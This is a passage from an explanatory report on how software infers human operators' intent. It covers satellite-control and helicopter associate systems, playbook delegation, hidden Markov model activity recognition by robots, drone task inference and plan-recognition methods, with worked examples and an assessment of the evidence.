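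Fourteen of the 16 measures showed no statistically significant difference. On the other two, operators did better with Ally. They dealt faster with failures that stopped the data flow completely, and they answered more of the unscheduled requests correctly. These two differences are weak evidence that Ally was better, because the threshold for significance was 0.10. At that threshold, 16 measures would produce 1.6 significant differences on average by chance if the two kinds of assistant were equally good. Ten participants are too few to rule out modest differences on the other 14 measures. Callantine and colleagues later described the experiment as finding no significant differences.

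The cadets got more unscheduled requests right because they knew Ally made mistakes on them and checked its answers. To decide whether the centre could support a contact, Ally estimated when the operator would give the command and checked the equipment for that period only. It could not work out, as a person might, that waiting 30 seconds would solve the problem. Some cadets also found ways of working with Ally that detected software failures better than either could alone.

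In questionnaires, the cadets rated Ally as more efficient and the human assistant as more natural. Mitchell adds in *OFMspert* that the cadets liked the flexible interface but wanted more ways to hold a dialogue with the software and clear up misunderstandings.

The experiment is better evidence for the whole design than for its inference of intent. Much of Ally's help came from constant monitoring, which does not require knowing what the operator is trying to do, and the operator delegated jobs explicitly. Inference mattered more for offers and reminders, where Ally had to judge whether a job was still unfinished. The experiment compared Ally only with a human assistant, not with a version of Ally without ACTIN, so it did not show how much inference contributed.

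### Where procedure runs out

Callantine and colleagues state that this kind of inference needs information about the state of the system, knowledge of the operator's goals, and standard operating procedures. Satellite control supplies all three, and most of its activities have a clear beginning and end. When the group applied OFMspert to the Boeing 727, an airliner with an older style of cockpit, the results were disappointing. Navigating that aircraft is largely a continuous activity, which a network of separate states represents poorly.

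Even in the control centre, ACTIN records little about how someone works. Suppose two operators have to replace the same recorder. One opens a single schedule and switches to the first free recorder. The other compares three schedules to find a recorder that will stay free for the whole contact. ACTIN links all these requests to the same job, finding an unbooked recorder, and correctly infers the same goal and plan for both operators. Its log would show some of the difference, because it records how many actions supported each job and when they occurred. But ACTIN has no step that uses this information to estimate how much each operator values speed over a lower risk of further interruption.

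A third operator might look for spare recorders before anything has failed. If the recorder then breaks, this person may be the quickest of the three to replace it, but ACTIN cannot match the early requests to any expected action. A possible remedy that Mitchell mentions is to count every otherwise unexplained action as planning or browsing, but this would put careful preparation in the same category as aimless clicking.

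In the model, taking down a finished chain is the operator's highest priority, because no other satellite can use the equipment until then. But this priority comes from the centre's needs and is the same for every operator. The group had listed "to complement individual human preferences" among OFMspert's objectives in 1988. Ally accommodated those preferences by letting each operator use the buttons to choose what to delegate, so it did not have to infer them.

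## The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate: letting the crew see and correct the inference

Ally's operator pressed buttons to tell the software which jobs to take on. In the US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, buttons displayed the software's inference about what the helicopter crew was doing, and a pilot could press them to correct it.

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate adapted the Air Force's Pilot's Associate to attack and scout helicopters, which have two pilots. Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, put its cost at nearly $80 million, which made it the Army's largest research and development programme for much of its life. McDonnell-Douglas, which soon merged with Boeing, won the contract in 1995. The work ended in 1999 with a year of test flights in a modified Apache.

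Christopher Miller, later an advocate of plays, worked on the cockpit interface at Honeywell. His 1999 paper with Matthew Hannen of Boeing, *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, describes two layers of software. The lower layer ran advanced sensors, radios and targeting equipment, each doing one job without reference to the crew's goals. The upper layer, the associate itself, merged the sensor data, assessed the battlefield and the aircraft's health, suggested plans and managed the displays.

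### From evasive flying to a new map

The associate kept a network of the tasks a crew could perform in the aircraft, with alternative methods for each. Each mission had its own version of the network, made before take-off to match the mission plan. In flight, the pilots' actions and outside events started and ended tasks, much as events do in the operator function model.

A component called the Crew Intent Estimator dealt with departures from the plan by comparing the crew's actions with templates of known plans. Miller cites Andes for this technique in *Assuring Human-Centeredness in Intelligent Rotorcraft Cockpits*. If the crew seemed to have taken up a different task, the estimator revised the network.

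In Miller's example, which covers about two minutes of a reconnaissance mission, the crew unexpectedly meets an enemy. The crew responds with a set of tasks called "actions on contact", which are manoeuvring to avoid detection, scanning with its sensors and sending a report. If the sensors detect the enemy, the associate starts these tasks automatically. But the sensors can be wrong and cannot detect small-arms fire, and in those cases the estimator has to rely on the crew's behaviour. If the pilot is flying evasively, swinging the weapons round and talking on the radio, the helicopter has probably met an enemy. The inference therefore gives the software information about the battlefield as well as about the pilot.

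The displays follow the task:

| Task the associate believes is active | What the crew sees |
|---|---|
| Flying towards the area | A map of a wide area, with routes and other navigation symbols |
| Actions on contact | A sensor page, a flight page and a closer map of the threat, with enemy symbols in place of navigation symbols |
| Attack | A weapons page for the copilot in place of the flight page, and a window recommending a combat position, placed where it hides as little as possible |

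Whenever the set of active tasks changed, the interface looked up the information each task required and assembled a layout for each pilot's three main screens. It scored the layout, with penalties for missing information, displays in unexpected places, instability and a high estimated workload. If time allowed, it tried other layouts and kept the best one. Most of these recalculations did not change what the crew saw.

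The designers wanted the same calculation to divide work between the crew and the automation. The crew might allow three ways of reporting an enemy: the copilot does it, the automation does it with the copilot's approval, or the automation does it alone. The crew could mark one of these as strongly preferred, and the interface would weigh that preference against benefits such as a lower workload. Time and money ran out before the designers could include this in the simulator tests. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes a later helicopter associate that shifts work between crew and automation according to the crew's tasks and workload.

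Such a score comes closer to representing priorities than the constraints in a plan-goal graph do, because it trades competing qualities against one another. But those qualities concern layout and workload, and the score has no term for how much risk a pilot would accept to finish the mission sooner. The software also didn't infer the pilots' preferences, because a designer recorded them before the mission. Miller and Dorneich report that users often abandoned their first ideas about how they would like to interact with an associate after even a short time with a real one. A pilot who had approved of automatic reports might change their mind after the first one was sent.

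### Four buttons on the instrument panel

In *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition*, Funk and Miller explain why the crew needed to see the inferred task. They had worked with both associates and thought the Pilot's Associate had been somewhat too autonomous. They also thought pilots might not trust even software that always inferred their intent correctly. They compare such software to a "strong but silent" crew member, a type that research on airline crews had found undesirable.

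Their everyday example is a car with an intelligent navigation aid. The driver mentions to someone that they need milk, and the aid tells the driver to turn right. Unless the display shows a new destination, the driver cannot tell whether the aid has recognised the change of plan or is still following the old route, and so has little reason to trust the instruction, even though it may be correct.

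Funk and Miller also describe a trade-off between workload and predictability. Users can adapt a system to the situation themselves, which is extra work, or let it adapt itself, which makes it less predictable. They think a system for complex situations probably cannot both reduce workload and be perfectly predictable. Designers can still choose the balance, for example by giving users an easy way to correct the software.

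The helicopter had four small illuminated buttons at the upper right of each pilot's main instrument panel. They showed, in text, the current phase of the mission and the most important task of the pilot, the copilot and the associate. A pilot could press the buttons to replace an inferred task with another. Miller and Dorneich paraphrase one such correction as the pilot telling the associate to stop trying to help with an attack that the pilot does not intend to make at this point.

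Correcting the inferred task should take less effort than correcting the displays, because the pages, symbols and map all depend on that task. A pilot who could correct only the displays would have to undo each change separately, and the associate's inferred task would still be an attack. Pilots who did not want automatic display changes could switch off any or all of them on a separate page.

### Four crews in a simulator

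Boeing tested the associate in a full-mission simulator at Mesa, Arizona, in February and March 1998. Eight pilots took part, in four crews that trained and flew together. The pilots averaged 10.8 hours of simulator training and 13.9 hours in the classroom. Each crew then flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of 1 to 1.5 hours, with the associate in seven of the scenarios and two of the missions. People played the wingmen, the artillery and the command post, and the crews chose their own tactics.

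The helicopter had the advanced sensors and other equipment in both conditions, so only the associate differed. (Heers and Casper (1998), in *Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation*, describe another simulation for the programme with four crews, but it compared two sets of equipment.) Pilots rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100:

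| Workload measure | Equipment alone | With the associate |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 57 | 46 |
| Time pressure | 62 | 46 |
| Physical demand | 54 | 40 |
| Effort | 63 | 49 |
| Frustration | 53 | 46 |

All these differences except the one for frustration were statistically significant, and mental demand also fell significantly. Pilots rated themselves about half a point more effective on a five-point scale with the associate, but the workload questionnaire's question about performance showed no significant difference.

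The drop in workload is large enough to matter to a crew, but the test was small. The two pilots in a crew flew the same missions, so the eight sets of ratings are closer to four independent cases. Miller's paper contains no measurements of how well the missions went, because the analysis was still under way. The comparison also covers the whole associate, including its planners and merging of sensor data, so the intent estimator may account for only a small part of the drop.

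In these tests, the estimator could infer only one task, actions on contact. On average, the pilots rated how often the associate recognised this task when it should have at 4.15 out of 5, or roughly "frequently". They rated how often it wrongly started the task when they meant to fly on past the enemy between "seldom" and "now and then" on average. After such a false alarm, the map might zoom in and drop the navigation symbols just when the crew needed them.

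Planned attacks also caused trouble, judging by Miller's list of improvements for the flight tests, which includes distinguishing better between the two tasks. They are easy to confuse because the crew meets an enemy, manoeuvres and aims its weapons in both, but expects to do so only in a planned attack.

Pilots said they overrode or corrected the automatic display changes somewhere between "seldom" and "now and then", and that they did so least often for the choice of symbols. These are the pilots' impressions rather than counts, and they concern the pages, windows, symbols and map. Miller does not report how often anyone used the four buttons to correct an inferred task, which would have been the most direct evidence of whether the buttons worked as intended.

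The pilots liked the buttons, although some complained of too little training in using them. On a scale where 4 means "of considerable use" and 5 means "extremely useful", they rated the display of the mission phase 4.4, the displays of the two pilots' tasks 4.3 each, and the display of the associate's task 4.0. All eight pilots left every automatic display change switched on throughout their full missions with the associate.

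Miller suggests that the buttons, along with the associate's predictable behaviour, may have made the pilots more tolerant of its mistakes. This is plausible, but every crew that flew with the associate had the buttons, so the test cannot separate the buttons' effect from that of the rest of the interface.

The associate then flew in more than 90 flight tests. Aviation Week's *Apache Tests Power* reported that the Army and Boeing believed it was ready to move to operational aircraft. In 2006, Miller and Dorneich listed several later Army programmes that used its technology. They gave no figures for how accurately it inferred tasks in flight or how often crews corrected it, so the evidence on both comes from eight pilots' questionnaires.

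### How far the buttons answer the opacity objection

The buttons are relevant to Schneider's objection that operators cannot easily inspect or correct an associate's model of their intent. He thinks this keeps associates from truly coordinating with people. He includes the helicopter programme among his examples, but elsewhere in his dissertation he notes that rotorcraft associates can get feedback or a statement of intent directly from the pilot.

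The second description fits the four buttons better. A pilot could read the associate's conclusion and replace it without knowing anything about the templates behind it. The other parts of the associate could also read its conclusions, because the task network was in shared memory. An agent from another manufacturer would presumably have had no access to it.

However, the buttons do not show why the associate made its inference. Suppose one changes to "actions on contact" while the pilot is turning to avoid a hill. The associate may have misread the turn, and the pilot should then override the change. But if a sensor detected an enemy at the same moment, overriding the change would be dangerous. An enemy symbol on the map might show the pilot which explanation is right, if there is time to look for one.

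The display also shows only the most important task for each crew member, so a wrong inference about a less important task could affect the screens without appearing on any button. Corrections may not last from one flight to the next. According to Miller and Dorneich, few associate programmes had the money to include learning, so a template that produced a wrong inference from a pilot's habits would probably do so again.

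The buttons therefore do a lot to help the crew correct the associate's mistakes, but much less to show its reasoning. They also work only for mistakes about tasks. If the associate correctly infers that the task is an attack but suggests a position this pilot finds too exposed, selecting a different task would not help. The pilot can reject the suggestion, but cannot use the buttons to explain that they would give up a clear shot for better cover.

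Based on the associate programmes, Miller and Dorneich offer the personal opinion that designers in general should not rely too heavily on inferred intent, because operators may feel they are not in control and may be right. They write that highly trained people in life-threatening situations will resist this. Miller had by then worked on associates for 17 years.

### Calling a play

If pilots want to state their intent anyway, the software could let them do so from the start. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a "playbook" for people who direct unmanned aircraft. Each play names a plan that the operator and the software both know.

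In Miller's prototype, the operator might choose "Airfield Denial", an attack that stops an enemy from using an airfield. The software defines this as flying in, attacking and flying out, with the option of suppressing the air defences first. The operator has to add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator can also choose the aircraft and whether they fly in formation or dispersed, or leave such details to an automated planner. The planner then completes the plan or reports that it is impossible because, for example, the aircraft lack the fuel to reach the target. As few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

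A play avoids the associate's false alarms because the software does not have to infer which mission the operator has in mind. It also gives both sides a name for the plan, which makes later changes easier to discuss. However, the operator has to make the selections. That is reasonable at a desk before a mission, the setting for which Miller's group built this prototype. It is less attractive for a pilot under fire, whose evasive turn has already given the associate the information it needs.

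Schneider's point about the details a play leaves open applies here. Two commanders could both call "Airfield Denial", one wanting the aircraft to arrive as early as possible and the other wanting them to stay hidden. Software given only the name of the play has no basis for choosing between a direct route and a safer one.

Miller has a partial answer to this. Calling a play is one of five kinds of delegation he describes. A supervisor can also state a goal, list things to avoid, list things to include, or set a "policy", which assigns values to good and bad outcomes. The planner can add up these values for each plan and choose the plan with the best total. Miller's group had developed a policy system to divide communications capacity on a battlefield according to a commander's guidance.

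In the airfield example, a policy might set priorities by assigning 6 penalty points if enemy radar tracks the aircraft and 4 if they arrive late (the numbers are invented). A direct route through radar coverage would get 6 points and a longer route around it would get 4, so the planner would choose the longer one. If enemy bombers were about to take off, the commander might raise the penalty for lateness to 9 without changing the play, and the planner would switch to the direct route.

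Schneider is willing to let people state the mission and the play, so he and Miller differ mainly over where the priorities should come from. Miller has a supervisor write them down, so anyone can inspect them. Schneider would have the software estimate them from the environment, the state of the system and the operator's actions, because priorities change with the situation. A written policy can cover different situations too, but someone has to anticipate them and express preferences as numbers. Many experienced pilots would find it easier to choose between two routes than to say how many points of lateness equal one point of exposure.

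### When to ask instead of guessing

The software can also ask when it is unsure, as the email assistant of Lesh and colleagues did. An agent built on a language model can ask in ordinary words and use an answer that nobody listed in advance, which isn't possible with four buttons. But a question takes time to answer, so the agent still has to decide when to ask.

Suppose the associate estimates a probability *p* that the crew has met an enemy. Changing the displays by mistake would delay the crew by 10 seconds, failing to change them when needed would delay it by 20, and answering a question would take 3. The expected delay is then 10 × (1 − *p*) seconds if the associate changes the displays and 20 × *p* seconds if it leaves them alone. With these invented figures, the associate should ask when *p* is between 0.15 and 0.7, leave the displays alone when *p* is lower, and change them without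 asking when *p* is higher.

If the crew were so busy that an answer took 12 seconds, asking would never be the best choice, because changing the displays without asking could delay them by 10 seconds at most. An agent that asks therefore still needs to infer intent and realistically estimate how likely it is to be wrong. An overconfident agent will guess when it should ask. If the agent underestimates how busy the crew is, it will ask too often, and the crew may stop answering.

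## Kelley and colleagues (2008): a robot that recognises activities from movement

The helicopter associate, OPAL and ACTIN all had a record of the switches and controls their operators used, but a robot watching people cross a room can observe only their movements. In 2008 Kelley, Tavakkoli and colleagues at the University of Nevada, Reno, described such a robot in *Understanding Human Intentions via Hidden Markov Models in Autonomous Mobile Robots*. It could tell whether a person was following someone, meeting them, passing them by, picking up an object or dropping one off. The group wanted the robot to recognise the activity before it was over, when it could still help or get out of the way.

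A meeting has stages, such as approaching and stopping, but the robot receives only a stream of noisy measurements and cannot directly observe which stage a person has reached in their mind. Kelley and colleagues therefore used hidden Markov models, in which unseen states follow one another and each produces observable signals.

### How a hidden Markov model works

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Hidden Markov Models*, explain the idea with an example by Jason Eisner. A climatologist in 2799 wants to know which days in the summer of 2020 were hot in Baltimore. The weather records are lost, but a diary lists how many ice creams its author ate each day. The weather is the hidden state, and the number of ice creams is the signal.

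Three sets of probabilities define the model. The starting probabilities give the chance that the first day is hot (0.8 in the example). The transition probabilities give the chance of each kind of weather given the previous day's weather. For example, a hot day follows a hot day with probability 0.6. The emission probabilities give the chance of each diary entry given that day's weather. The author eats three ice creams with probability 0.4 on a hot day and 0.1 on a cold one.

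The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, and that each signal depends only on the state that produced it. Neither assumption is quite true of people walking. The first implies that someone who has been approaching for ten seconds is no more likely to stop in the next moment than someone who has just set off. The second implies that errors in successive readings are unrelated, but a camera that misplaces a person in one frame will often misplace them in the next. However, the assumptions keep the calculations short enough for a robot to finish while people are still moving.

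Kelley and colleagues used three standard algorithms for the model. The *forward algorithm* calculates how probable a sequence of signals is under a given model. The *Viterbi algorithm* finds the most probable sequence of hidden states behind the signals. The *Baum-Welch algorithm* estimates the model's probabilities from examples.

### Signals that describe change

The robot has a separate model for each of the five activities. In the meeting model, the hidden states include wandering, approaching and stopping. In the model for passing by, the person approaches and then continues forward. Kelley and colleagues treat the hidden states as the person's intentions. In this report's terms, each activity is a small task and its hidden states are subgoals.

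The signals come from two measurements, the distance to the other person and the angle between the walker's heading and the direction to that person. The robot fed the models only the trend in each measurement (increasing, decreasing, constant or unknown), which gives 16 possible signals. Two people who meet get closer to each other in any building, so a model trained in one room should also work in another.

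The angle helps distinguish meeting someone from walking past them, which distance alone would not do because it falls in both cases. People who are about to meet turn to face each other, so the angle shrinks. When someone is only walking past, the other person moves towards the edge of their view and the angle mostly grows.

### Learning from the robot's own behaviour

The robot collected examples by performing the activities itself. For instance, it already had controllers for following a person, and while following someone it logged how that person's distance and angle relative to it were changing.

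The log contained only signals. If it had also recorded the hidden state at every moment, the probabilities could have been calculated by counting. For example, if the robot was approaching at 100 moments and went on to stop after 20 of them, the transition probability would be 0.2. Without the states, the Baum-Welch algorithm starts from a guess at the probabilities, uses the guess to estimate how often the robot was in each state, recalculates the probabilities from these estimated counts, and repeats until the probabilities barely change.

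Jurafsky and Martin warn that the starting guess matters a great deal in practice, and that designers often fix the structure of the model by hand. Kelley and colleagues also chose the states and decided which could follow which, then let the algorithm estimate the probabilities. Extra examples helped a lot when there were fewer than ten, but made little difference beyond 15 to 20.

### Taking the other person's viewpoint

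The trained models describe an activity from the viewpoint of whoever is doing it, but during recognition the robot stands to one side. Two people walking towards each other across its field of view may hardly change their distance from the robot. The robot therefore has to work out what each person would measure from their own position.

It does this in four steps:

1. It locates both people relative to itself, using a camera to find them and a laser rangefinder to measure how far away they are.
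2. It moves the origin of its coordinates to one of them and turns the axes to match that person's heading.
3. It recalculates where the other person is from there.
4. It records whether the distance and angle are increasing, decreasing or constant.

The idea comes from psychological work on how people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Kelley and colleagues report that they knew of only one earlier robot that recognised intentions, built by Gray and colleagues (2005), and that it also took the human's perspective. That robot compared the person's completed actions with its own tasks, and could help finish a task if the person got stuck. The Nevada robot worked on a finer scale, within a single action.

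The companion article, *An Architecture for Understanding Intent Using a Novel Hidden Markov Formulation* (Kelley, King and colleagues, 2008), explains how the robot estimates a person's heading. The method treats people as facing the way they are walking, and keeps their last heading when they stand still. A person who stops and turns to greet a friend would therefore seem to the robot to be facing the wrong way when the angle matters most.

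### Meeting or passing by: a worked example

The forward algorithm updates one number for each hidden state whenever a signal arrives:

αₜ(j) = Σᵢ αₜ₋₁(i) × aᵢⱼ × bⱼ(oₜ)

Here αₜ(j) is the probability of getting the first *t* signals and ending in state *j*, aᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*, and bⱼ(oₜ) is the probability that state *j* produces the latest signal. The sum of the final α values over all states is the probability of the whole sequence of signals.

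Suppose each model has just two states and three possible signals, with these invented emission probabilities:

| Signal | Meet: approaching | Meet: stopping | Pass by: approaching | Pass by: moving past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer, angle smaller | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Closer, angle larger | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| No change | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In both models, the person starts by approaching. At each step, the person begins to stop with probability 0.2 in the meeting model, or begins to move past with probability 0.4 in the passing model. The person never goes back to approaching in either model.

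The first signal is "closer, angle smaller". Its probability is 0.7 under the meeting model and 0.4 under the passing model. The second is "closer, angle larger". Under the meeting model, the person may still be approaching (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.112) or may have begun to stop (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.014), a total of 0.126. Under the passing model, the person may still be approaching (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.120) or may be moving past (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128), a total of 0.248. Passing by now leads, and the third signal decides whether it stays in front:

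| Signals so far | Meet | Pass by |
|---|---|---|
| Angle smaller | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| Angle smaller, larger | 0.126 | 0.248 |
| Angle smaller, larger, smaller | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Angle smaller, larger, larger | 0.022 | 0.177 |

One misleading reading can make the wrong activity the more probable one, and in this example one good reading corrects it. Two in a row make passing by eight times as probable as meeting.

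The robot then runs the Viterbi algorithm only on the leading model. In the last row of the table, three sequences of states could have produced the signals under the passing model. The person may have been approaching throughout (0.036), moving past from the third signal (0.038) or moving past from the second (0.102). The forward algorithm adds these to get 0.177. The Viterbi algorithm keeps only the largest, so the robot selects the sequence in which the person began to move past at the second signal.

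A real run has far more signals. With five states and 30 signals, there could be up to 5³⁰ (about 10²¹) sequences. The forward algorithm avoids listing them by merging all the sequences that reach the same state before moving to the next signal, so it needs only about 750 small steps.

Kelley and colleagues scored only the latest 30 signals, which cover about two seconds at about 15 frames per second. They found this number by trial and error. They limited the sequence because probabilities shrink towards zero as it gets longer (see the table), and because people start and change activities without warning, so old signals may belong to an activity the person has finished. With a shorter window, the robot would react faster to a change, but a few bad readings would mislead it more easily.

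### Twelve correct cases

In the test, a small wheeled robot called a Pioneer 2DX stood still and watched two people. They performed following, meeting and passing by twice each, so that the robot saw these activities from different viewpoints, and picking up and dropping off once each. For meeting and passing by, the group scored the robot's conclusions about each person separately, so the eight runs gave 12 cases. The group judged all 12 correct. In 10 of them, the robot ranked the right activity highest before 10% of the run had passed and kept it there until the end.

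The companion article gives the figures for ten of the cases, without picking up and dropping off:

| Case | Point in the run after which the right activity always led | Share of the run in which it led |
|---|---|---|
| Following, first run | 1% | 99% |
| Following, second run | 4% | 96% |
| Meeting, first run, person 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Meeting, first run, person 2 | 47% | 86% |
| Meeting, second run, person 1 | 8% | 92% |
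| Meeting, second run, person 2 | 52% | 48% |
| Passing by, both runs, both people | 0% | 100% |

In the second meeting, the robot took person 2 to be passing by. Both papers say it corrected itself "toward the end", although the table puts the correction just after halfway. Either way, the robot was wrong about this person for more than half of the run, and the case still counted as a success because it eventually recognised the right activity. A robot that had to decide early whether to clear a path would have made the wrong choice. While the robot was wrong about person 2, it correctly took person 1 to be meeting someone, but the method didn't account for the fact that a meeting needs two people.

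Kelley and colleagues attribute the mistake to small variations in the signals calculated from person 2's viewpoint and to the similarity of the two activities. This explanation fits the worked example, where one reading of the angle reversed the order.

The two people also performed two longer sequences of four activities each, such as passing, meeting and then taking turns to follow. The group reports that the robot adapted quickly to each change and illustrates this with snapshots rather than timings. These sequences are closer to ordinary life than the separate runs, so timings for them would have been more useful.

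Eight successful runs are encouraging for a first demonstration, but they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 30%. The robot's choice was also easier because every person it watched was doing something on its list. It always named the activity with the highest score, so it would have labelled someone walking over to read a noticeboard as meeting, passing or another listed activity. Requiring a minimum score before naming any activity might have helped, though the group would have needed recordings of unlisted activities to set it.

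The people interacted with each other while the robot watched, so they were not its teammates either. Kelley and colleagues left open what the robot should do after recognising an intention. The test therefore produced nothing comparable to the workload ratings from the helicopter simulator or the comparison of Ally with a human assistant.

### The same movement with different goals

Even a perfect model of movement could not tell some goals apart. *Context-Based Bayesian Intent Recognition* (Kelley, Tavakkoli and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of someone reaching for a chess piece. The hand may move in the same way whether the person is setting up the board before a game, making a move during it, or tidying up afterwards.

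Their solution was to let the context set the prior in Bayes' rule, as the drop in oxygen did on the imaginary space station. In the example of meeting and passing by, the likelihoods after two signals were 0.248 for passing by and 0.126 for meeting. If people in a lobby stop to meet four times as often as they pass, the priors are 0.8 for meeting and 0.2 for passing by. Multiplying the likelihoods by these priors gives 0.101 for meeting and 0.050 for passing by, so meeting is about twice as probable.

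The group tested this in a lobby. Without context, the robot ranked the right activity first for 65.8% of a meeting for one person and 72.4% for the other. With context, the figures rose to 97.8% and 100%. The improvement is large, but the context favoured the answer that happened to be right. The same prior should make the robot slower to recognise people who are just passing through, and the published results have no figures for them. *Integrating Context into Intent Recognition Systems*, a 2010 account of the test by Kelley, King and colleagues, calls the scenarios "contrived".

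In the 2012 paper, Kelley and colleagues also criticise the main measure used in 2008, which was whether the robot ended up with the right intention. It did so again in every scenario, but they comment, "In practice this means very little." They consider the share of time for which the right intention ranks first much more interesting.

A second kind of context was the object in the person's hand. Software counted which verbs went with which nouns in the Simple English Wikipedia and a few hundred sentences from children's books. If "water" was the object of a verb ten times, and the verb was "drink" in four of them, the software set the probability that someone handling water intended to drink it at 0.4. For a full glass, the software kept only verbs that occurred with both "full" and "glass".

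This saves a designer from listing the uses of every object, the kind of work that made plan-goal graphs laborious to build. But it assumes that people do things about as often as they write about them. The list for a full plate began sensibly with "eat" and went on to "think-of" and "sell". The list for an empty glass contained only "hold" and "break", although most people would fill or wash it.

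With these lists, a small humanoid robot called Nao watched someone eat and do homework. It offered a pen when the person reached for paper and offered to throw away an empty plate. Kelley and colleagues report no delays or misread intentions in these scripted scenes. This was the group's first test in which the robot helped the person whose intention it had inferred. The designers still had to tell the robot which objects and activities to expect, and they doubted that their simple way of triggering responses would work outside the laboratory.

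### Later work with aircraft and drones

Similar movements are also hard to tell apart in flight. Grace (2021), in *Intent Recognition on Fixed-Wing Aircraft*, combined a hidden Markov model with a library of flight manoeuvres and used the Viterbi algorithm to find a pilot's intended path. The method worked on computer-generated flights, except when two manoeuvres were very similar. With human pilots in a simulator, the inferred states matched the intended ones poorly, though they followed what the pilots actually flew. This is a problem for software meant to correct a pilot's errors, which needs to know the intended path.

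Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Mitigation and Intent Inference*, describe a system that uses neither hidden states nor training examples. In it, a drone works alongside a ground vehicle driven by a person. The tasks are at known places. Either partner can do some of them alone, while others, such as reaching an injured person, need both. The drone estimates which task the driver is heading for without asking.

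It gives each remaining task a score of exp(−0.3*d* + *c*), where *d* is the driver's distance from the task in metres. The term *c* measures direction, and is 1 if the driver is heading straight for the task, 0 if it is off to one side and −1 if it is directly behind. Suppose task A is 4 metres straight ahead, task B is 2 metres behind and task C is 5 metres to the left. The scores are 0.82, 0.20 and 0.22, which give task A a probability of 0.66 after division by their sum. (The full method also blends in the previous estimate so that the result does not jump about.)

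The drone acts on the estimate if the most likely task has a probability of at least 0.5 and the drone is not already committed to another task. It joins the driver if the task needs both of them, and otherwise looks for a different task. This is more useful than always following the driver, because sending two machines to a task that needs only one would waste effort.

In simulation, the task with the highest estimated probability was the one the driver completed next 84% of the time, or 91% when the driver behaved rationally and 71% when the driver behaved ambiguously. In an indoor test with real vehicles, the figure was 95%. The real team finished in an average of 20.6 seconds, compared with 27.6 seconds when the drone went to the nearest unfinished task. This comparison tests the estimate and the rules for dividing the work together, so it does not show how much of the time saved came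 from inferring the driver's target. There were only three tasks to choose from.

### What movement could reveal about priorities

The Nevada group came closest to addressing a difference in priorities in the 2012 paper, with two scenarios in which someone leaves a building, either on a normal day or in an evacuation. Someone evacuating presumably cares more about speed. But the experimenters showed the robot the same footage both times and supplied the context, so it could not detect hurry for itself.

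Its signals would have made this hard even with separate footage, because strolling towards a door and running towards it both produce "distance decreasing". Kelley and colleagues suggest adding rates of change, such as a fast increase or a slow decrease, to make the models more accurate. These would also let a robot notice that a person is moving faster than usual. The robot would need to know the person's usual pace, because a slow walk may mean caution, a heavy bag or a sore knee.

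Routes may be more informative than speed. Suppose someone walks 14 metres around a wet floor when the direct way across it is 10 metres. At an ordinary walking pace, the detour adds about three seconds. If the person noticed the wet floor and knew both routes, they were willing to spend at least three extra seconds to avoid slipping. One choice gives only a lower limit, but several choices with different detours could narrow the estimate. Neither the Nevada robot nor the drone keeps the records needed to make this estimate.

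A preference that the machine does not represent can also distort its estimate of the goal. In the drone example, suppose the driver still wants to reach task A but turns left to avoid debris. Task C is now straight ahead, and A and B are off to one side. Before blending with the previous estimate, the probability of A drops from 0.66 to 0.21 and that of C rises to 0.42, so the detour looks like a change of target. To interpret the turn correctly, the drone would need data on the debris and an estimate of how strongly this driver prefers to avoid it.

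## Plan recognition as planning: comparing behaviour with what a rational agent would do

OPAL, ACTIN and the helicopter associate relied on designers to write down in advance how people do each task. Another approach is to describe only what each action does and how much time or effort it takes, and let planning software work out how a sensible person would pursue each goal. The observer then compares the person's behaviour with those plans.

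### From a library of plans to a list of actions

Kautz's recogniser is the classic example of the older approach. CLAIR Lab's *PAIR tutorial slides AAAI 2026* (2026) reproduce a library about cooking from his 1986 paper with James Allen. General activities such as preparing a meal are at the top, with dishes and steps such as making noodles below them. Separate statements exclude some combinations, such as making fettuccine Alfredo and fettuccine marinara in a single act.

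Kautz wanted conclusions that the observations and some explicit assumptions fully justify. One assumption is that the plan library is complete. If it lists marinara sauce only with fettuccine and with chicken, an observer who sees a cook making the sauce for pizza would wrongly conclude that the cook is making one of those two dishes.

Blaylock and Allen (2004) point out that the running time of most earlier recognisers grew exponentially with the number of goals, and that recognisers based on logic could not choose between goals that all fitted the observations.

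Lesh and Etzioni (1995), in *A Sound and Fast Goal Recognizer*, made recognition much faster and removed the need for a plan library. Their program tracked the commands people typed into the Unix operating system. It used descriptions of what each of 22 commands requires and what it changes or reveals. A library might in principle need an entry for every combination of commands, and 22 commands have over four million combinations.

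The program starts with a list of possible goals and removes those that cannot explain the user's commands. It assumes that every command contributes to the user's goal, either directly or by making a later command possible. In one example, the user first moves to a directory called "papers". This rules out looking for a free printer, because changing directory would not help. The user then lists the files. They may still want to know how much memory the directory uses, since they could look up the size of each file and add up the sizes, although a single command would be quicker. Then they search one file for the word "motivating", which does not help measure memory, so the program removes that goal too.

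Lesh and Etzioni tested the program on students in their department, who received goals in plain English and tried to achieve them. The program considered 249 goals: 129 kinds of file search, 15 other goals and the 105 possible pairs of those 15. It needed an average of 1.4 seconds of processor time per command and found every goal that was inconsistent with the commands. However, it rarely reduced the list to one:

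| Student's goal | Goals left at the end |
|---|---|
| Find a file named "core" | More than half of the 249 |
| Find a file that contains "motivating" and has a name ending in ".tex" | 37, all of them searches for a file containing some word |
| Find a machine with a low load, and check whether Etzioni is logged in to another | The right pair only |
| Compress all the large files in part of the file system | 15, all of which include compressing the files |

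A list of 37 goals can still be useful if the goals have something in common. In the second case, the program had established after an average of four commands that the student was looking for a file containing some word. That was 12 commands before the student finished, early enough for an assistant to offer a better search. But each result comes from only two to four students. Lesh and Etzioni also barred some commands and removed apparent typing errors.

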